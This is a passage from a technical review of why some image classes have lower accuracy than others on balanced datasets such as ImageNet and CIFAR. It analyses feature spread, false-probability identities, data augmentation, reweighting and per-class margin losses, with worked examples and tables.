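If the four nearest neighbours are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away, the estimated dimension is 1.7. If they are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 units away, it is 8.5, because in a space with many dimensions the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Doubling every distance changes neither result, so the estimate measures something different from variance.

Ma and colleagues applied a refined version of the estimate to convolutional networks and vision transformers, averaging over ten training runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and Caltech-101, classes with higher dimension, more curvature or more holes had lower accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because, with only ten classes, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The researchers conclude that geometric complexity causes the unequal accuracy, but they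 measured only correlations.

*Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) lists volume, curvature, intrinsic dimension and spectra as properties linked to class performance, but describes research on balanced data as limited. It also reports widespread differences between classes in object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them.

### Why spread costs accuracy

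Kaushik and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Two classes, A and B, have normally distributed features with means θ and −θ and covariance matrices Σ_A and Σ_B. A linear classifier with direction w and no bias picks A when w · h is positive. For an image of A, the score w · h has mean w · θ and variance wᵀΣ_A w, and the classifier errs when the score falls below zero. By symmetry, the same holds for B, so

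error of class c = Q( w · θ / √(wᵀΣ_c w) )

where Q(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies above z. The numerator is the signal along the classifier's direction, and the denominator is the class's spread along that direction. If the signal is 1.5 and the spread is 1, the error is 6.7%. Doubling the spread raises it to 22.7%.

The direction w affects both the signal and the spread, so spread alone does not determine the error. For example, suppose the class means are (1.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1), and w points along the line between them. Class A has a standard deviation of 1 in both features, while class B has 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The signal is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. A's spread is √3.25 = 1.80 and B's is √(1.5² × 1 + 1² × 4) = 2.5, so the errors are Q(3.25/1.80) = Q(1.80) for A and Q(3.25/2.5) = Q(1.30) for B. The table adds two other directions.

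| Classifier direction w | Error of A | Error of B | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1) | 3.6% | 9.7% | 6.6% | 6.1 |
| (1, 0.25) | 4.5% | 5.9% | 5.2% | 1.4 |
| (1, 0) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0 |

The features are the same in every row, and B is always the more scattered class. The gap is six points when the classifier uses the line between the means, and it disappears when the classifier uses only the first feature. The average error is almost the same in both cases. The most accurate of the three directions uses a little of the second feature and leaves a small gap. Finding that hard classes have widely spread features therefore does not rule out the classifier as a cause of their errors. The spread matters to the extent that it lies along the directions the classifier uses.

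We can write the variance along w in terms of the eigenvalues λ_i and eigenvectors v_i of the class:

wᵀΣ_c w = the sum over i of λ_i × (w · v_i)²

A large eigenvalue does no harm if w is perpendicular to its direction. This may explain why, in the ImageNet results, the first few eigenvalues correlated only weakly with accuracy in most networks. The directions with the largest eigenvalues might reflect differences such as lighting or viewpoint that the classifier has learned to ignore, but nobody seems to have checked this.

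#### When the classifier learns its own direction

In practice, w depends on the spread of both classes. Kaushik and colleagues derived the errors for this case too and checked them in simulations with 500 features and 1,000 training examples. When they multiplied all of one class's eigenvalues by a growing factor, that class's error rose steeply, and the other class's error rose less. Only the spread changed, so it caused the gap between the two classes' errors in the simulation.

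In another simulation, half of one class's eigenvalues were large and half were small, and the researchers varied the share of large eigenvalues in a second class. Both classes did best when the second class had only small eigenvalues, but the gap between them was smallest when the two spectra matched. Making an already compact class more compact can therefore help every class and still widen the gap.

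The theory behind Zhu and colleagues' margin loss also links spread to error, but more loosely. It gives an upper bound on a class's error and does not predict the actual error. One term in the bound grows with √(‖μ_c‖² + s_c²), where s_c² is the total variance. At the typical ImageNet ratio of spread to the length of the mean, 0.33, doubling the spread raises this term by only about 14%.

### The probability that a class takes from other classes' images

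In 2024, Cui and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what they call model prediction bias, which is the total probability that the network gives to a class c on images of other classes. Here F_c, for false probability, denotes this total, and T_c, for true probability, denotes the total that c receives on its own images.

F_c is highest for hard classes on balanced ImageNet and for frequent classes on long-tailed data. The researchers measured the balanced case with a ViT-B. Images of easy classes contributed little, images of medium classes leaned slightly towards medium and hard classes, and images of hard classes leaned clearly towards other hard classes.

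#### Deriving the identity

The link between the two totals, which came up earlier with the confusion matrix, follows from the training of the biases. Raising a class's bias b_c raises its logit by the same amount on every image, so the loss has the same slope with respect to both: the class's probability, minus one on its own images. At convergence these slopes add up to zero over the training set, so the class's probabilities add up to n_c, its number of training images:

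F_c + T_c = n_c.

If a class has 1,000 training images with a mean true-class probability of 0.9, then T_c is 900. This is 100 short of the 1,000 its own images could contribute, and the probabilities that images of other classes assign to it add up to exactly 100.

Cui and colleagues state the result for the logits, but it depends on the classifier having a free bias for each class. A fixed ETF without biases need not satisfy it. Weight decay also disturbs it if it applies to the biases, in which case

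F_c + T_c = n_c − N λ b_c

for N training images and a weight decay of λ. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and λ = 0.0001, a bias of 0.1 shifts the total by about 13 images out of 1,280, or 1%. Methods that blend pictures and their labels change the count as well, because the identity then applies to the blended labels.

#### Why balanced and long-tailed data seem to disagree

Accurate classes receive the most false probability on long-tailed data, but inaccurate classes do on balanced data. Cui and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by class size, and dividing by n_c makes the explanation clearer. The probabilities in the table are invented.

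| Class | Training images | Mean probability on own images | False probability received | Per training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, easy | 1,000 | 0.98 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Balanced data, hard | 1,000 | 0.70 | 300 | 0.30 |
| Long-tailed data, frequent | 1,280 | 0.90 | 128 | 0.10 |
| Long-tailed data, rare | 5 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 |

Since T_c cannot be negative, a class with five images can receive at most five units of false probability, however badly the network recognizes it. A frequent class easily receives more than that even when the network recognizes it well. The false probability per training image is always one minus the mean true-class probability, so it is highest for the class that the network fits worst, on either kind of data.

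#### Whether false probability causes low accuracy

The identity equates the probability wrongly assigned to a class with the probability missing from the class's own images, but it does not show which causes the other. It therefore does not support the argument by Cui and colleagues that, on balanced data, a high F_c necessarily leads to low accuracy because learning from false positives overwhelms learning from true positives.

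The sizes of the pulls and pushes during training are also evidence against the idea that one overwhelms the other. By the training rule described earlier, a class's own images pull on its weight vector with a total strength of n_c − T_c, and all other images push on it with a total strength of F_c. These totals are equal at convergence for every class, easy or hard. They are also equal at the start of training if the data is balanced and every class begins with the same probability. With 1,000 classes of 1,000 images, each total is then 999. An imbalance could arise in between, but nobody seems to have measured one.

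A thought experiment shows how the causal reading can fail. Suppose the class with 1,000 images, each with a true-class probability of 0.9, gets its 100 units of false probability in tiny amounts from very many other images. Lowering its bias by 1 cuts the false probability to about 37 units, but also lowers the probability on the class's own images from 0.9 to 0.77. Removing false positives this way cannot correct any wrong answers on the class's own images. Moving its features away from those of its neighbours would both reduce the false probability and raise the probability on its own images, which suggests that the overlap in features causes both problems.

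The identity also doesn't directly constrain results on test images. If a network gives the training images in every class a mean true-class probability of 0.999, each class of 1,000 images loses one unit of probability to other classes and receives one unit from their images, even if the network does very badly on some classes in the test. High false probability on hard classes is best treated as a symptom that can help identify which classes overlap.

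### What might make the features poor

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the overlap: varied scenes, similar classes, too few training images to cover the variety within a class, and the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns. These reasons can all apply at once. The features of a class with varied pictures are more likely to overlap with those of neighbouring classes, especially if the class has only a few training images of each kind.

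#### Varied scenes

Cui and colleagues suggested in 2024 that hard classes appear in more complex scenes than easy ones. Their evidence is mainly measurements of feature variance, along with example pictures. But feature variance measures variety in the pictures only indirectly, because it also rises when a network has learned a class badly.

There is some evidence that a class's spread depends partly on the network. Kaushik and colleagues found that classes with similarly large eigenvalues in a ResNet-50 had very different ranks in a ViT-B. If spread depended only on the pictures, the two rankings should agree more closely. A better test would measure the variety of each class's pictures without using the network under investigation, for example by having people count the kinds of scene in a sample.

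#### Similar classes

In 2020, Benz and colleagues favoured the explanation that hard classes resemble other classes, as cats and dogs do, the two classes with the lowest accuracy in CIFAR-10. They suggested measuring similarity by averaging the logits of each class's images and taking the cosine between the averages. This explanation fits both the concentration of false probability among hard classes and the improvement in the volume measure after correcting for distance. Similarity alone cannot explain why one of two similar classes does much worse than the other. For that, the classes must differ in spread, or the boundary must favour one of them.

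It is also hard to predict from the pictures alone which classes a network will separate poorly. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured how well networks separate pairs of broad CIFAR-100 classes. The distance between the average pictures of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation. This crude pixel measure is therefore a poor predictor, but the result leaves open whether distances between features would do better. The rankings of pairs by difficulty agreed to some extent across all the models they tried, but only weakly for some, such as a support vector machine and a classifier on pretrained features.

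#### Too few images for the variety

A thousand training images may be enough for ostriches but too few for screens, which appear in more varied kinds of picture. If a class consists of five kinds of picture, each kind has 200 images on average, but if it consists of fifty, each has only 20. Cui and colleagues argue that with so few examples a network may learn the background of some scenes and confuse the class with others that share it. On this view, a dataset with the same number of images per class can still have too few of each kind in the more varied classes.

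In *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, Pukowski and Osmani (2025) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR and estimated each image's difficulty from its margin, averaged over all passes through the training set. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They then gave harder classes more images and removed the easiest images from easier classes. Repeating existing images of hard classes, or interpolating between them, had almost no effect on the gap between hard and easy classes.

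New pictures from a diffusion model, an image generator, did narrow the gap between easy and hard classes, from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Choosing the hardest generated pictures instead of random ones nearly doubled the reduction. Repeated images give a class more weight in the loss but no new information, so their contrast with generated pictures suggests hard classes lack informative examples. Removing images from the easy classes could account for some of the narrowing, although average accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Five-sixths of the CIFAR-100 gap remained, which may mean the generator adds too little variety or a shortage of images is only a small part of the problem.

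Bell and Sagun found a similar benefit in a different task, estimating people's ages from photographs. Their ResNet-18 did worst on people annotators had labelled as Black, although every racial group had the same number of images and the same age distribution. Giving that group about 1.6 times as many images narrowed its gap with every other group. Showing the model the group's existing images twice as often also helped, but less.

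#### A preference for simple patterns

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Bell and Sagun asked whether this simplicity bias makes a network favour easy parts of the data at the expense of difficult ones. They trained one network on an easy group of images and another on a difficult group, and recorded the difference in accuracy. Then they trained a single network on both groups and divided the new difference by the old. A ratio above 1 means that training on both groups together increased the difference.

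In one of their tasks, the easy group was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the difficult group was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Flowers and medium-sized mammals shared one label, and aquatic mammals and carnivores shared the other. The network eventually classified all the training images correctly, but its test accuracy on the difficult group stayed lower than when a network was trained on that group alone.

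Over 30 such tasks, the ratio was 1.19 ± 0.12 for a ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a small early convolutional network. The LeNet result may only mean that the network was too weak to do well on either group. If 0.12 is a standard error, the ResNet-18 result is 1.6 standard errors above 1. Even if the true ratio is 1.19, training the groups together accounts for only about 16% of the observed difference, and the rest remains when a separate network is trained on each group.

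The ratio was highest early in training, at around 1.2, and later settled slightly above 1. Widening the ResNet-18 also brought it close to 1. Simplicity bias therefore seems to be a minor cause of the gap in large, fully trained networks and a more plausible one in networks whose training stopped early. Applying the result to ImageNet requires some caution because the groups in these experiments were pairs of classes. The accuracy of a single class cannot be measured in isolation, since its errors depend on which other classes the network can predict.

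## Testing the diagnosis by changing the training

If poor features cause the errors on hard classes, training that improves the features should correct many of those errors. Giving hard classes more weight in the loss should instead mainly move errors between classes, because shifting the boundary between two classes with overlapping features cannot help both. In 2024, Cui and colleagues tried both approaches on ImageNet, and the results broadly fit these predictions. How well they support the diagnosis depends on the measure of improvement, since hard classes start with more errors to correct.

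### Better features and heavier weights

The researchers improved features mainly through data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. AutoAugment applies operations such as rotation and shearing in combinations chosen by an automatic search. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. The researchers also tested masked-image pretraining and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related images and different features to unrelated ones.

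To reweight balanced data, Cui and colleagues first measured each class's difficulty by the mean probability that a trained network gave to the correct class on that class's validation images. They then used this mean as the class's frequency, so a class with a mean of 0.4 counted as half as common as one with 0.8, and applied two methods designed for long-tailed data. One was logit adjustment. At full strength (τ = 1), the harder class's logit must exceed the easier class's by an extra ln 2, or 0.69, for an image of the harder class to reach the same loss as before.

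| Change | Network | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined augmentation | ViT-B | 94.0 → 95.4 | 84.1 → 86.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 80.8 → 83.6 | 29.8 → 26.5 |
| Masked-image pretraining | ViT-B | 94.3 → 95.4 | 84.3 → 86.6 | 64.8 → 68.9 | 81.1 → 83.6 | 29.5 → 26.5 |
| Contrastive learning (GPaCo) | ResNet-50 | 93.4 → 93.8 | 82.0 → 82.7 | 62.0 → 62.6 | 79.1 → 79.7 | 31.4 → 31.2 |
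| Reweighting (logit adjustment) | ResNet-50 | 93.1 → 91.7 | 81.1 → 79.8 | 59.4 → 61.4 | 77.8 → 77.6 | 33.7 → 30.3 |

Augmentation and masked-image pretraining helped all three groups, and hard classes gained the most points. The two gains cannot be added together, because both comparisons end with the same network, one removing its augmentation and the other its pretraining. Without pretraining, extending a shorter run to 300 passes also raised accuracy on hard classes, from 59.6% to 64.8%. This gain was larger than the one pretraining then added.

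Contrastive learning gained less than a point in every group. Starting a ResNet-50 from MoCo's self-supervised weights improved hard classes by only 0.2 points, within the usual variation between training runs. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues found that a contrastive loss that uses labels improved both easy and hard classes by 0.3 points in a CLIP ResNet-50. A method designed to improve features therefore doesn't necessarily help hard classes much.

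Reweighting raised accuracy on one group and lowered it on another, but part of this effect may come from how the groups were chosen, because the baseline ResNet-50's own accuracies define the three groups. The two ViT-B comparisons largely avoid this problem because their groups come from a different network.

On CIFAR-100, reweighting raised accuracy on hard classes by 0.3 points and lowered it on easy ones by 0.7. LfF and JTT, two methods that emphasise misclassified images, lowered accuracy in all three groups. CutMix raised accuracy on hard classes from 70.1% to 73.9% and left it at 92.2% on easy ones.

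### Points gained and errors removed

Whether augmentation favours hard classes depends on the measure. The following figures are original calculations from the published ImageNet accuracies.

| Change | Points gained, easy and hard | Errors removed, easy and hard | Shift in standard deviations, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined augmentation | 1.4 and 4.7 | 23% and 13% | 0.13 and 0.13 |
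| Masked-image pretraining | 1.1 and 4.1 | 19% and 12% | 0.10 and 0.11 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.4 and 0.6 | 6% and 2% | 0.03 and 0.02 |
| Reweighting | −1.4 and 2.0 | −20% and 5% | −0.10 and 0.05 |

Points gained are the right measure of where the extra correct answers are. The three groups have about the same number of test images, so hard classes accounted for about 55% of the net reduction in errors from augmentation. But they had 62% of the errors before augmentation, so their share of the reduction was slightly less than proportional.

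The share of errors removed is more useful for comparing the risk of failure between classes. Before augmentation, the ViT-B was 6.0 times as likely to misclassify an image from a hard class as one from an easy class. Afterwards it was 6.8 times as likely, although the accuracy gap had narrowed by 3.3 points.

The accuracy gap between easy and hard classes is the usual measure of equality, but it also shrinks when accuracy on easy classes falls. Reweighting narrowed the gap by 3.4 points, about as much as augmentation did, but raised accuracy on hard classes less than half as much. Anyone who reports a smaller gap should therefore also report the accuracy of each group.

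For diagnosis, the last column most closely reflects the geometry of the features. In the earlier example of bell curves on a line, a class's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations its mean lies from the boundary. Augmentation raised accuracy on easy classes from 94.0% to 95.4%, which corresponds to a move from 1.55 to 1.68 standard deviations. It raised accuracy on hard classes from 64.2% to 68.9%, a move from 0.36 to 0.49. Both groups moved by the same distance, 0.13 standard deviations, but hard classes gained more points because more of their images lie close to the boundary, where a small shift changes the prediction.

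This calculation is rough because it treats each third of the classes as a single average class. Still, it suggests that augmentation and pretraining improved the ViT-B's features evenly and did not repair a defect specific to hard classes. Almost any general improvement should produce a larger gain in points on hard classes, so the larger gain is only weak evidence for a particular cause.

### Whether errors disappear or move

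Per-class accuracy alone cannot show whether a hard class gained at the expense of its neighbours, but precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, can help. If training only shifts a boundary in favour of a class, its accuracy rises and its precision usually falls, whereas both can rise if the features separate the classes better.

Pukowski and Osmani gave hard classes more training images and easy classes fewer. In one experiment, they set aside part of CIFAR's training data and then used these real images to enlarge the hard classes. The gap between hard and easy classes narrowed by about one point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100. But differences in precision between classes grew, because the network assigned more images to hard classes, some correctly and some incorrectly.

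They concluded that the trade-off is unavoidable, since classes with low accuracy also tend to have low precision (the correlation was 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on CIFAR-100). But that correlation does not rule out a change to the features that improves both. Average accuracy and precision mostly held steady or rose slightly in their experiments, so the new images probably improved the features somewhat as well as moving the boundaries.

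Changing the training targets can also redistribute errors. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) reports that distillation significantly changed the student's accuracy on 10% to 32% of classes in datasets including CIFAR and ImageNet, compared with ordinary training. A higher temperature, which makes the teacher's probabilities more even, preserved more of the teacher's differences between classes.

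### Classes that lose from augmentation

The average for a group can rise while some of its classes get worse. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) tested this with random cropping, which trains a network on randomly chosen parts of each picture. The researchers varied the smallest part that a crop could keep, from the whole picture down to 8% of its area, and averaged the results of 20 ResNet-50s for each setting.

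Stronger cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Averaging over 20 networks removes most of the random variation between training runs, but all 20 were tested on the same 50 images per class. A statistical test gave evidence against an improvement for 4.5% of classes at the 95% confidence level and for 2.6% at the 99% level. Chance alone would produce such evidence for at most about 1% of classes at the 99% level.

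The harm depends on the network. At the 95% level, the figure was 1.0% for a small vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. The harm can also occur without altered pictures. Weight decay, which only shrinks the network's weights, failed the same test for 30.3% of classes in the ResNet-50.

Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet backbones and trained new linear classifiers to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist. Cropping during the ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one of these classes from 70% to 30%. The new classifiers did not use the old class weights, so the harm must have come through the features. This class is an extreme case selected from the 10,000, but it shows that augmentation can make features worse for a particular purpose.

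#### Overlapping crops and ambiguous labels

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of augmentation's harm to overlap between related classes. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still keep the label "car". The network can then learn to predict "car" for pictures of wheels.

Labels account for much of the rest. The 50 classes that suffered most from strong cropping lost about five percentage points of accuracy on average with the original ImageNet labels, but only about one with the ReaL labels, which accept several answers per picture. In these networks, accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but with the ReaL labels it was highest under the strongest cropping.

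The researchers sorted the confusions that became more common with cropping into four types. About 53% were between similar objects, such as "frying pan" and "wok", and 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as "academic gown" and "mortarboard". Another 16% were between nearly identical classes. The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow", and ambiguous labels cannot explain those.

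Stronger cropping made the network predict "sunglasses" more often for pictures of both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", two nearly identical classes. This raised accuracy on "sunglasses" and lowered it on "sunglass", much as if someone had raised the bias for "sunglasses" in the linear classifier. An intervention meant to improve features can therefore also change which of two overlapping classes the network predicts more often.

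A small shortage of images may add to the problem. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer training images than the others, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that 21% of these classes were among the most harmed.

#### Changing the right class

Balestriero and colleagues found in 2022 that leaving pictures of the harmed classes uncropped did not restore accuracy on those classes. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the classes with the largest increase in images wrongly assigned to them. To improve accuracy on "wheel", for example, one would crop pictures of "car" less heavily. For each such class, they chose the cropping strength that minimised the total of its missed images and the images wrongly assigned to it.

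| Cropping | All classes | 50 most harmed | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Removing cropping from the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by another 11 points. A plausible reason is that the network then has no close-ups labelled "wheel" to train on, while crops of cars still supply close-ups labelled "car". Milder cropping for the competing classes recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points that mild cropping for every class would recover, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. The result is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the classes and cropping strengths using the same images they used to score the final networks.

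Other methods adapt augmentation to the class. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) frames the problem as a two-player game and reports that, with this approach, augmentation widens the range of class accuracies less.

In 2024, Kaushik and colleagues altered test pictures without retraining the network. They ran two versions of each picture through it, one with zoom blur and one with artificial snow. For each class, they kept the logit from the version in which that class's training features were less spread out. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, from about 65% with either version alone, and the gap between the best and worst classes narrowed. Combining two versions of a picture often improves accuracy anyway, so a plain average of the logits would be a useful comparison.

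### Larger margins for scattered classes

Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed their training method specifically for hard classes. Their margin loss, which requires a larger lead for classes with long or scattered features, raised accuracy on hard classes by two points when they applied it to frozen features. For training the whole network, they added a term that makes each class's features more compact. For an image with features h, this term is

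ln[1 + sum over other images of the class of exp(‖h − h⁺‖² − 2s̄)]

where h⁺ stands for the features of another image and s̄ is the average squared spread over all classes. Within a class, the average squared distance between two images is twice the class's squared spread. If s̄ is 1, two images may be a squared distance of 2 apart before the term pulls on them strongly. A class with a squared spread of 2 has an average squared distance of 4 and exceeds this allowance, while a class with a squared spread of 0.5 has an average of 1 and stays within it.

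They tested each part separately with a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100.

| Training loss | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5 | 71.0 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 27.8 |
| Same margin for every class | 84.6 | 70.8 | 56.5 | 70.6 | 28.1 |
| Per-class margins | 85.1 | 72.9 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 24.7 |
| Compactness term, no allowance | 85.0 | 72.2 | 57.6 | 71.6 | 27.4 |
| Compactness term | 85.4 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 72.3 | 26.6 |
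| Per-class margins and compactness term | 85.9 | 73.8 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 24.0 |

Using the same margin for every class did not help, so the improvement came from varying the margin between classes. The compactness term likewise helped hard classes more when it allowed an average amount of spread than when it pulled every pair together. With both parts, the method removed 12% of the errors on hard classes and 9% of those on easy classes. It therefore helped hard classes more by either measure, unlike augmentation on the ViT-B.

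The 3.7-point gain that per-class margins give on CIFAR-100's hard classes is surprisingly large. With typical ImageNet features, a class with twice the usual spread would get a margin only about 9% larger. If the margins on CIFAR-100 differ as little, the gain came from a small change, and an independent replication would be valuable.

The method also helped in a small test on CIFAR-10, where the researchers trained on only a tenth of the data. Accuracy on "cat" rose from 62.5% to 71.6%, while "automobile", already the best class, rose from 91.4% to 92.1%.

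The results on ImageNet are less consistent. With a CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.6% on hard classes and from 91.1% to 91.5% on easy ones, which cut errors by about 7% and 4%, respectively. With a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, errors fell more on the easy classes. Accuracy on those rose from 88.5% to 89.9%, a 12% reduction in errors, while accuracy on hard classes rose from 52.6% to 55.9%, a 7% reduction.

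The margin method and augmentation seem to work well together. For the CLIP ResNet-50, AutoAugment alone raised hard-class accuracy by 1.1 points, the margin method alone by 3.2, and both together by 4.7.

A test on long-tailed CIFAR-100 combined the margin method with logit adjustment, which corrects for class size. Logit adjustment alone raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes from 5.4% to 15.6% but lowered it on the easiest third from 69.6% to 66.9%. Adding the margin method improved both groups, to 18.9% and 68.1%.

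### Why whole-network training cannot assign the fault

The 3.7-point gain from per-class margins could come from better classifier weights, better features or both, so it does not show that the classifier was at fault. The margins act on the logits, but the loss also sends gradients back through the linear classifier to the backbone. Changing the margin of a class therefore changes how strongly its images' features move towards the correct weight vector and away from the others.

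Conversely, the compactness term contains no class weights but still changes them, because it moves the features and the weights then adapt. In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, the smallest angle between any two class weight vectors rose from 58.4 to 81.8 degrees with the full method. Better-separated features would also pull the weight vectors apart, so this increase does not show that crowded weight vectors had caused the errors. The difference in feature spread between easy and hard classes also shrank, so both parts of the network changed.

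The network's confidence, measured as the average lead of the correct class's probability over its closest rival's, rose from 0.236 to 0.435 for easy classes and from 0.093 to 0.289 for hard ones. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a smaller gap between the groups. The ratio of the easy-class lead to the hard-class lead did fall, from 2.5 to 1.5, but the difference between them barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.146.

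To separate the two effects, one could freeze an ordinarily trained backbone and a backbone trained with the margin method, then fit two new linear classifiers to each, one with each loss. The hard-class accuracies below are invented.

| Frozen backbone | New classifier with cross-entropy | New classifier with per-class margins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53% | 55% |
| Margin training | 56% | 57% |

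Changing only the classifier's loss adds two points (first row), and changing only the features adds three (first column). Changing both adds four points rather than five, because the margin-trained features leave less for the new classifier to improve. The same design would work for augmentation or pretraining, provided that all the new classifiers learn from the same images, preferably ones that neither backbone was trained on.
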